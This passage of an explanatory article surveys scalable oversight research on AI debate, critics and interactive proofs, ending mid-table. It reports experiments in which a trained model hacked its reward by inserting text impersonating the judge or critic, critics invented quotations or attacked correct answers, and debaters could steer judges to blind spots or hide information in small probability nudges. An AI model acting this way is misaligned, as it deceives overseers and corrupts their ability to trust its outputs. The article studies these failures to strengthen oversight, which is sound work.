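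The lower score is the relevant one for scalable oversight, because nobody will have the correct answer to give the critic. Even people find this task hard. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was. The final labels relied partly on AI models and on the lead author's decisions, especially for the 24 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning.

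### When questioning one model is enough

The judge can question the model that gave the answer instead of using a critic. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (September 2026) worked out when this can expose a false claim, even if the model is trying to hide it. They borrowed from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince someone with limited resources.

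The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organiser then picks a requirement at random and asks the model to show that the schedule meets it. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can see the conflict by comparing the two entries, regardless of the model's answer. The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check and accepts it after enough passes.

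This works because a false claim has a known chance of failing each check, however cleverly the model answers. Asking the model whether it is sure gives no such guarantee. Ordinary follow-up questions don't either, because the model can steer the judge away from the problem. The judge can still ask them, but should count only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

Each check needs a fairly large chance of exposing a false claim. If a schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check misses the conflict 99% of the time. It would take 299 random checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%, so the organiser would do better to go through the whole list once. If each check instead had an even chance of exposing a false claim, five checks would reduce the risk to about 3%.

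Some problems in mathematics have checks like that. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives a third table $C$. Doing the multiplication by hand is slow. The judge can instead choose a random column $x$ of zeros and ones, and compare $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. If $C$ is wrong, the results differ at least half the time.

People also make mistakes while checking. If the judge carries out each check correctly with probability $c$, and a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

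$$1-c(1-q)$$

Zhang and colleagues use this to compare five small checks with one large one, with the same total effort for each. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. In their example, the judge does the full multiplication correctly only about 94% of the time, so the judge could accept up to 6.2% of false claims. Each small check is easier to do correctly, so with five of them the judge accepts at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones.

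These figures rest on assumptions about how demanding each task is, not on measurements of people. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too. The paper's simulations don't show whether the assumptions hold for people, because another model played the judge and the results varied with the task and the models.

There is also some evidence that splitting up an argument makes it harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People caught some bad arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

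The method stops working when the judge makes too many mistakes, as could happen with the physics derivation. Suppose a non-physicist does each check correctly only half the time, and a correct check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim. It would take 11 passed checks to guarantee that the risk of accepting a false derivation is below 5%. But the chance of doing all 11 correctly is about one in 2,000, so a true derivation would have almost no guarantee of being accepted. The analysis doesn't cover the wealth tax example, because the method applies only to claims that are definitely true or false.

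Random questioning is slow because the judge doesn't know where to look. In the schedule with one conflict among 100 requirements, a critic that knew about Lee's double booking could point straight to it, and the organiser would need only one check.

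## Why truth might win a debate between models

Because a critic can also invent errors, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting a second model answer back. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and the other loses. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself many times. After training, they could skip the debate and use the model's answer directly, because the training is meant to teach the model to give answers that would survive a debate.

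The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues didn't say they had proved this, and they thought researchers would have to test it separately in each setting.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim follows if four things are true:

1. An argument for a false answer has a flaw somewhere.
2. An opponent as capable as the model making the argument can find the flaw.
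3. The two models can narrow their dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge decides that step correctly.

Debate requires that somebody be able to explain the flaw in a bad argument. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) makes this assumption explicit and extends it to bad objections and bad replies to objections, whose flaws must also be explainable.

The opponent has a reason to look for flaws, because finding one wins the debate. Since both debaters are copies of the same model, the opponent should also be about as good at finding flaws as the other is at hiding them. In the original proposal, the models choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a false one, and both may give the same answer.

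The rules keep a debate to a single line of argument, so it can be short even when a full discussion would be enormous. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might have felt sure of Bali at the start and sure of Alaska after the objection. The debate therefore continues, however sure the judge feels, until one model has no further argument that it predicts would change the judge's mind. If the first model switches from Alaska to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was enough to beat its original answer.

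Judges can sometimes decide the last step of an argument without understanding the subject. Suppose the models agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that this follows from the three points the models agree on.

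### Twenty halvings

Suppose a model, the proposer, reports the result of a computation with 1,048,576 steps. The judge can check one step but not a million. The proposer must also report the state of the computation halfway through, after step 524,288. If the opponent accepts that state, the error it alleges must come later, and otherwise it must come earlier, so half of the computation is no longer in dispute. The proposer then reports the state at the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on.

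After 10 rounds, 1,024 steps are left, and after 20 rounds, only one is. The models agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it, so the judge carries out the step and sees who is right. A computation of a billion steps would take only ten more rounds. A proposer with a wrong result loses, because a computation that starts in the right state and ends in a wrong one must go wrong at some step. An opponent that falsely attacks a correct result ends up disputing a correct step and also loses. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the computation involves no chance. Otherwise, two honest runs could have different midpoints.

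A derivation of a thousand lines would take ten rounds, with an intermediate formula as each midpoint. The non-physicist might still find the final line too hard. The models would then have to break it into smaller steps, and nobody knows whether they can always do so. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) connects debate to research on factored cognition, in which a person splits a hard task into pieces that each take a manageable time. Both methods depend on hard problems being divisible in this way.

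### Settling problems the judge could never solve

Halving also works on computations that nobody could finish. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. A proposer that claims there are 170 must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If it correctly says that 95 are below 500, it has to claim 75 in the upper half, which really has 73. The opponent points to the upper half, and they split that half again. For primes of up to 300 digits, the range shrinks to a single number in about 1,000 rounds. The judge checks that the counts add up and tests one number for primality, which takes a computer very little time. Counting all the primes would take far longer than the age of the universe.

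Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that has to finish quickly, so on its own it can solve only fairly easy problems. If a model supplies a solution for it to check, the program can also settle problems like a large sudoku, which are hard to solve but easy to check. If an opponent can reply, the program can settle whether a solution exists that no reply defeats, and each further exchange adds another layer of replies it can take into account. If the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, the program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

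Go illustrates the result. A novice can't tell whether a master's move is good, but can count the score after two masters have played the game to the end.

Most researchers believe that PSPACE contains problems far too hard for a quick program to solve alone, although nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that both models argue perfectly and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and didn't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem does show that, in principle, a debate can settle questions its judge could not answer alone.

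### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest proposer running on a real computer could not finish the calculation needed to count the primes with up to 300 digits correctly. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the models have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, an opponent may have good reason to think that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error.

Researchers ran into this problem when they tested debate on people. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments that used human experts in place of capable models. One expert honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading, and they looked for dishonest strategies that would reliably prevent this. In 2020 Barnes described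 one, which became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can easily produce a long false argument that its opponent can't refute with a reasonable amount of work.

Suppose, for example, that someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, and the proposer claims that the result is itself prime. The opponent can quickly test this and find that it is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a practical way to find them. The proposer splits its claim into two, that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. One of these is false, but the opponent can only guess which to challenge. The proposer then splits the challenged claim the same way. After about a thousand rounds, the chance that the opponent has guessed right every time is practically zero. The judge divides by the one remaining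 candidate, finds a remainder, and rules for the false claim.

The opponent could have won here by showing the judge the quick test, if the rules had allowed it to make its own argument. In a dispute about research, the opponent may have a well-founded suspicion but no such argument to support it.

Long false arguments win if the judge ignores the objection "there must be a mistake somewhere." But accepting it doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat any long correct argument by saying the same thing.

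### Procedures that both models can rerun

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with this by limiting what the models argue about. The question must come with a written procedure for answering it, which the models can carry out in full. Some steps may call for human judgement. For the mask claim, the procedure might be to find every laboratory study of cloth masks, judge whether each is sound, and combine the results of the sound ones. The models carry out every step, and the judge checks at most one.

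*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version of debate for judgements on which people vary. At each step the proposer states a probability, such as a 70% chance that a reviewer would call a certain study sound. The models pick the outcome by combining two random numbers, one from each side, so neither can choose it. If the opponent thinks the stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate there. The judge then collects many human judgements of that step and compares them with the proposer's figure. The proposer loses if the figure is too far off, and otherwise the opponent loses.

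Obfuscation doesn't work here because the opponent can rerun every step and find the error. A proposer with a true claim can win at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the opponent does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with realistic limits on computing power.

The number of human judgements depends on $K$, which limits how much the final answer can shift when the probabilities of individual steps are slightly wrong, and doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The proof sets $d=150K$, allows the proposer an error of $1/(4d)$ and has the judge take $192\,d^2\log 100$ samples. With $K=1$, the permitted error is about 0.17 percentage points, and the judge needs tens of millions of samples. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, but even with much smaller constants the judge would have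 to distinguish 70% from 70.2%, which takes a great many people.

The written procedure is the greater restriction. It must be short enough for the models to complete, and people would have to trust it to give the right answer. Few research questions come with such a procedure.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Letting the proposer break up a question however it likes would be more useful, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that natural ways of doing so bring back the original problem. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the proposer splits its claim into smaller claims. The opponent estimates the probability that each one is true and no longer has to find a flaw. The proposer then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

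Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 published papers support its conclusion. The opponent is confident that fewer than half do, but can't say which, so it gives each paper a probability just under 50%. If the proposer can't tell the sound papers from the unsound ones either, it can't pick a paper on which the opponent's figure is clearly too low. If the proposer can tell them apart, an equally capable opponent should be able to learn to do so too.

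This works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims don't overturn it. The claim about the 600-digit number isn't stable, because one factor in any range makes it false. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions but not necessarily on each one, and the opponent may have to tailor its strategy to the proposer's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove these two weaknesses.

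In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed, the opponent can either pick a smaller claim to dispute or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose again that the proposer claims 66 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, and that a majority would be enough to justify it. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the proposer claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. The opponent then objects that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that rests on many uncertain judgements and would fail if one of them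 were wrong.

Each paper's soundness may depend on smaller claims. If the argument goes five levels deep, with a one-in-four chance at each level, one debate has at least a $1/4^5$ chance, or 1 in 1,024, of exposing a false conclusion. About 3,070 debates would expose it with 95% probability. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean checking $99^5$ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

The physics derivation gains much less. If each of a million steps has to be right, and the opponent can only guess where the error is, finding it takes about a million debates.

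Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer questions if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it assumes nothing about how people answer. Reducing the number substantially would therefore require some theory of how people judge.

### Judges who err in a predictable direction

The proofs rely heavily on the assumption that human judges answer correctly, at least on average. Suppose the judge in the 3,070 debates wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. An honest proposer would then appear to be caught about 31 times and a dishonest one about 34 times, so the judge could hardly tell them apart.

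Asking several people about each claim would take more work and remove most random mistakes, but not the ones that everyone makes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) makes this distinction and concludes that debate needs the assumption that people don't make too many systematic errors in unknown places. Irving, in an online comment, suggested thinking of debate as a shortcut through a huge process in which people answer every smaller question. If people's biases would make the full process give the wrong answer, the shortcut can be wrong too, and this problem exists before anyone trains a model to debate.

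Debaters can make the problem worse because they influence which question the judge must answer. If a judge decides 95% of possible last steps correctly and always gets the other 5% wrong, a proposer that can steer every debate to a step in that 5% will win every time, whatever the truth. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) warned that debaters can direct their arguments towards such blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) discusses a paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this judge hacking. They argue that what matters is how judges do on the worst claims a debater can reach, not on the average claim.

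Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors have different blind spots, at most one of them is wrong about any given step, so the majority is always right. If they share a blind spot, all three are wrong about the steps that fall in it. Adding jurors can also make the verdict worse. If eleven jurors each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 75% of the time. On a question where each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. These are reasons to choose jurors who differ from one another, but whoever chooses them has to know which differences matter.

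Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people would reject arguments that contradict their beliefs. They suggested taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and not using debate on questions people judge badly. They also expected that judges below some threshold of competence would gain little from debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats this idea.

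There is some direct evidence that style can sway a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Speaking order mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

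This may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so its opponent never pointed the trick out. They also kept only debates in which a trick had swayed at least one of six test models. Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An opponent that exposed the trick might therefore undo some of its effect.

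### Saying only true things

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a biased view of the wider topic. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. In a debate about how much a wealth tax raised in one country, a model could defend the correct figure using only examples of rich people who moved abroad. The judge would get the figure right but might also conclude that such taxes don't work, without having heard any argument for that.

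They proved a narrower result about the protocol with stated probabilities. Because the protocol tolerates small errors, a proposer that believes the probability is 70% can report 70.1% or 69.9% without losing. A consistent pattern of these nudges, though not a single one, can carry information about a separate matter that the debate was not meant to settle. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and, while the nudges are small, with the square of their size. A long debate can therefore convey a lot of information even if every report is acceptable and the verdict is correct.

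To counter this, Holland and colleagues let the opponent check whether the reports lean the same way over many rounds. This catches persistent nudging, but it makes more work for the judge and covers only the strategy they studied. Their proof is about how much information the debate contains, not what a person would take from it. A person reading thousands of probabilities would not notice a bias of a tenth of a point. Choosing which true examples to present is probably the greater risk for human judges, but it is much harder to capture in a theorem.

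### Facts the judge has never learned

The protocols so far assume that models are better than judges at computation. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the more important difference may be that models have learned facts about the world that people haven't. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It probably succeeds because it has learned regularities in the proteins that exist in nature, even though it seems to solve an extremely hard computational problem.

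Halving doesn't help much with a fact of this sort. If two models disagree about whether a protein folds in a certain way, there may be no small steps a judge could follow from its chemical formula to its shape. Somebody would have to do an experiment. In a simpler example from Irving and colleagues, two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

Lechner and colleagues also object that the earlier theory shows a winning honest strategy exists, but not that a model can find it through training. In their setup, the debaters don't know at first which arguments the judge will accept, and they see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues then ask how many wrong answers the proposer gives before it learns.

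Competition isn't always the best way to learn. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that competing debaters never learn to solve, while debaters that cooperate solve them after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating debater still raises objections, but chooses them to find out what is true rather than to win.

Their other result is that a judge who is nearly always right can still be a poor teacher. For some problems, a learner that would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge must make a number of mistakes proportional to $d\times k$ when the judge gets $k$ debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels eventually add only about $k$ mistakes. The problems behind this result were constructed to be difficult, and the judge's errors may do less harm in real ones.

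### Debating a contested question

All four premises change when the question is whether wealth should be taxed. A false revenue forecast is a flaw, and so is a contradiction in an argument. But the cases for and against the tax might both be free of error and start from different ideas of fairness, in which case the opponent has no flaw to find. A capable opponent will still find something to say against either answer, and the judge may mistake a good objection for a refutation.

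Narrowing the dispute could still be useful. The models might agree on the revenue and on how many people would leave, and disagree only about whether it is fair to tax savings from income that was already taxed. The judge would then know what the disagreement is about, which many public debates never make clear. But the judge can't check an answer about fairness the way they check a division. They can only give their opinion, and another judge may hold the opposite one.

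The verdict then depends on who is judging. If 70% of people would side with the tax on the last step, a judge picked at random rules for it 70% of the time, and a jury of eleven deciding by majority rules for it 92% of the time. A larger jury makes the verdict more predictable but not more correct. Models trained on such verdicts would learn to steer each debate towards the consideration that most judges find decisive.

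Irving and colleagues did allow a model to argue that a question has no confident answer, and the judge should reward it if the argument holds up. On the wealth tax, a model could win by showing that people who accept all the same facts still disagree. But judges would have to be strict about accepting this argument. If a model could win any debate by saying that nobody can know, it would have no reason to answer questions that do have answers.

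## Experiments with debate on questions that have a known answer

The first experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people write debates of one or two turns about long stories, but reading the debates did not make judges more accurate. Later experiments hid the story from the judge. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited mostly student debaters, who could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argues for an assigned answer. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

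Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 60% of the time on their own, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

However, a question about a hidden story is a poor stand-in for one that is too hard for the judge. Khan's model judges were right 92.5% of the time when they could read the story themselves, so they could understand it and were only missing the text. The debaters supplied the relevant passages in quotations that a program confirmed as genuine. Much of the gain from debate may therefore come from the debaters finding evidence. The non-physicist, by contrast, has every line of the derivation but still can't tell whether it is right.

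*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, three of which had a text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, though consultancy is an easy baseline when answers are assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, it gave a small advantage or none.

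### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid no information from the judge. In their May 2026 experiments, a model called the proposer solved a problem, and a critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed with the solution. Both argued for their positions, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they also ran consultancies, in which the proposer defended its chosen answer without a critic.

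The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all of which a program can mark. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which counts right and wrong answers equally. The F1 score for right answers is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong answers it accepts, and $FN$ the number of right answers it rejects. The score for wrong answers uses the same formula, with right and wrong swapped and acceptance and rejection swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Judges who accept every answer get a low macro-F1, even when their accuracy is higher. For example, if a model is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378.

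| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

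Debate helped three pairs, and the small differences for the other two could easily be due to chance. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because training reinforces any wrong answer the judge accepts. On programming problems, a critic could give an input that made the program fail, and the judge could work through that one case.

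### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The judge also has to check what the critic claims instead of just summarising it.

A critic that is better at checking solutions than at writing them can still be of little use to a judge. In all five pairs, the critic solved 60–74% of the problems and scored 76–91% as a checker. But the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its own judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so these two critics had almost nothing to add.

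To find out whether judges were checking answers, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts. In the successful pairs, the judge had usually verified the answer for itself, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge verified the answer in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% and 53%. These two judges seem to have treated the critic's claims as something to report rather than check.

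The evidence that checking caused the gains is weaker. In all three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. In a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say that judges are probably just agreeing with the critic without checking. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

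If debate makes the judge about as good as the critic, the gain is roughly the critic's initial lead over the judge, so the condition about the critic follows almost from arithmetic alone. The condition is still useful because a developer can measure that lead before relying on debate, though only on questions with known answers.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can support a hypothesis but are too few to establish a general law. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so it is unclear which condition mattered. The successful pairs were also the most capable.

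In the successful pairs, debate beat the baseline of always accepting the proposer's answer. A judge's accuracy cannot be lower than its macro-F1, so the June scores imply accuracy of at least 83% for the larger Qwen pair, 77% for Opus and 90% for Gemini. The baseline would have given about 74%, 61% and 63%. But the judges might have done just as well by deferring to the critic.

The June update adds mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight pairings, and reports that debate outperformed consultancy in five. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge shown the solution with no further argument scored 0.750, so debate only undid the harm of letting the proposer argue unopposed. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, debate leads by about 5 points or more in four of the eight pairings. In the other four, it leads by at most 1 point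 or does worse.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs of the original experiments, so a developer could save money by asking for only one critique. One reader objected that without an adversary this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The objection is fair, because the critic was free to agree, so the experiments didn't test whether a judge can withstand a critic that is trying to win.

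### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but a critic rewarded for winning may get better either at finding errors or at fooling the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an encouraging result, but its debaters argued for assigned answers about stories the judge could not see. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported a test at Google DeepMind in which the model wrote its own solutions and nothing was hidden from the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace human ones.

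Each round of training works like this:

1. The proposer, which Kenton and colleagues call the generator, receives a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. It is the same model as the proposer, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and $r$ is the share of verdicts in the proposer's favour.
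4. The proposer's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. The algorithm updates the model in both roles. The judge is frozen, which means that it never changes.

The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to determine rewards.

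As in the original proposal, the critic is used only during training. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie if this makes the proposer's answers more reliable.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives: the same judge without a critic, and rewards based on the known answers. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with known answers. The share of the gap that debate closed is therefore

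$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 0.45$$

The score was 4.7 points lower with the weak judge alone than with known answers, and debate made up about 45% of the difference.

The two-point gain is small and comes from only four training runs with debate, three without a critic, and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is too high, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

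### A judge that stays reliable

After the peak, without a critic, the judge gave higher and higher rewards while the proposer's accuracy fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

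Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{A\,R\,C\,W}}$$

Here $TN$ is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, $A$ and $R$ are the total numbers of answers it accepts and rejects, and $C$ and $W$ are the total numbers of right and wrong answers. $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are defined as before. In the earlier example of a model that learned only to make its wrong answers more convincing, the MCC falls from about 0.61 to 0.14 while the judge's approval rate rises. Calculating the MCC requires an answer key.

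With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6%, but only a developer with an answer key could tell when it had peaked and stop training there. Other developers might train for too long and end up with a less accurate model that gets higher marks.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning rather than from debate itself, because slower learning could delay reward hacking. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable or why accuracy then stopped improving.

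### Why critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins whether the answer is right or wrong, the proposer gets nearly the same low reward either way and has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think models trained with debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers add a restriction like this.

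A drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. In one version, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to what it was with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Replies may therefore matter mainly when the judge is too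 weak to catch a false criticism alone.

A concurrent training experiment with a similar design had a less reassuring result. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were flawed, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version where the critic spoke last, it learned to approve the solution at first and then attack it when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that this experiment's mathematics problems were easier and that the model could already solve most of them.

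Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because the proposer can keep learning as long as right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones is mistaken about most right answers, but a right answer still receives four times as much reward on average. That judge's verdicts would be a poor guide for a developer who also wanted to use them to decide which answers to trust.

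Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the harder problems and more capable models in their experiment. But their preliminary runs without a word limit failed in a similar way, so the limit may explain much of the difference.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether the critic needs training. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and simulated training by favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Favouring the most effective critiques made no measurable difference.

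Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, critics that didn't train alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment's method can't teach a model a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A critic may need to adapt only when the proposer is learning such tricks. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out that training the critic helps.

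Protocols with stronger theoretical guarantees need testing too. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test a version of prover-estimator debate. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Letting models concede

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested a protocol in which models try to resolve their disagreement instead of competing. Two different models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the main point of disagreement, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending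 its first answer even if the other model had convinced it.

They used 620 difficult questions from three tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, on which exactly one of the two models matched the answer key. These are the judges' average results:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
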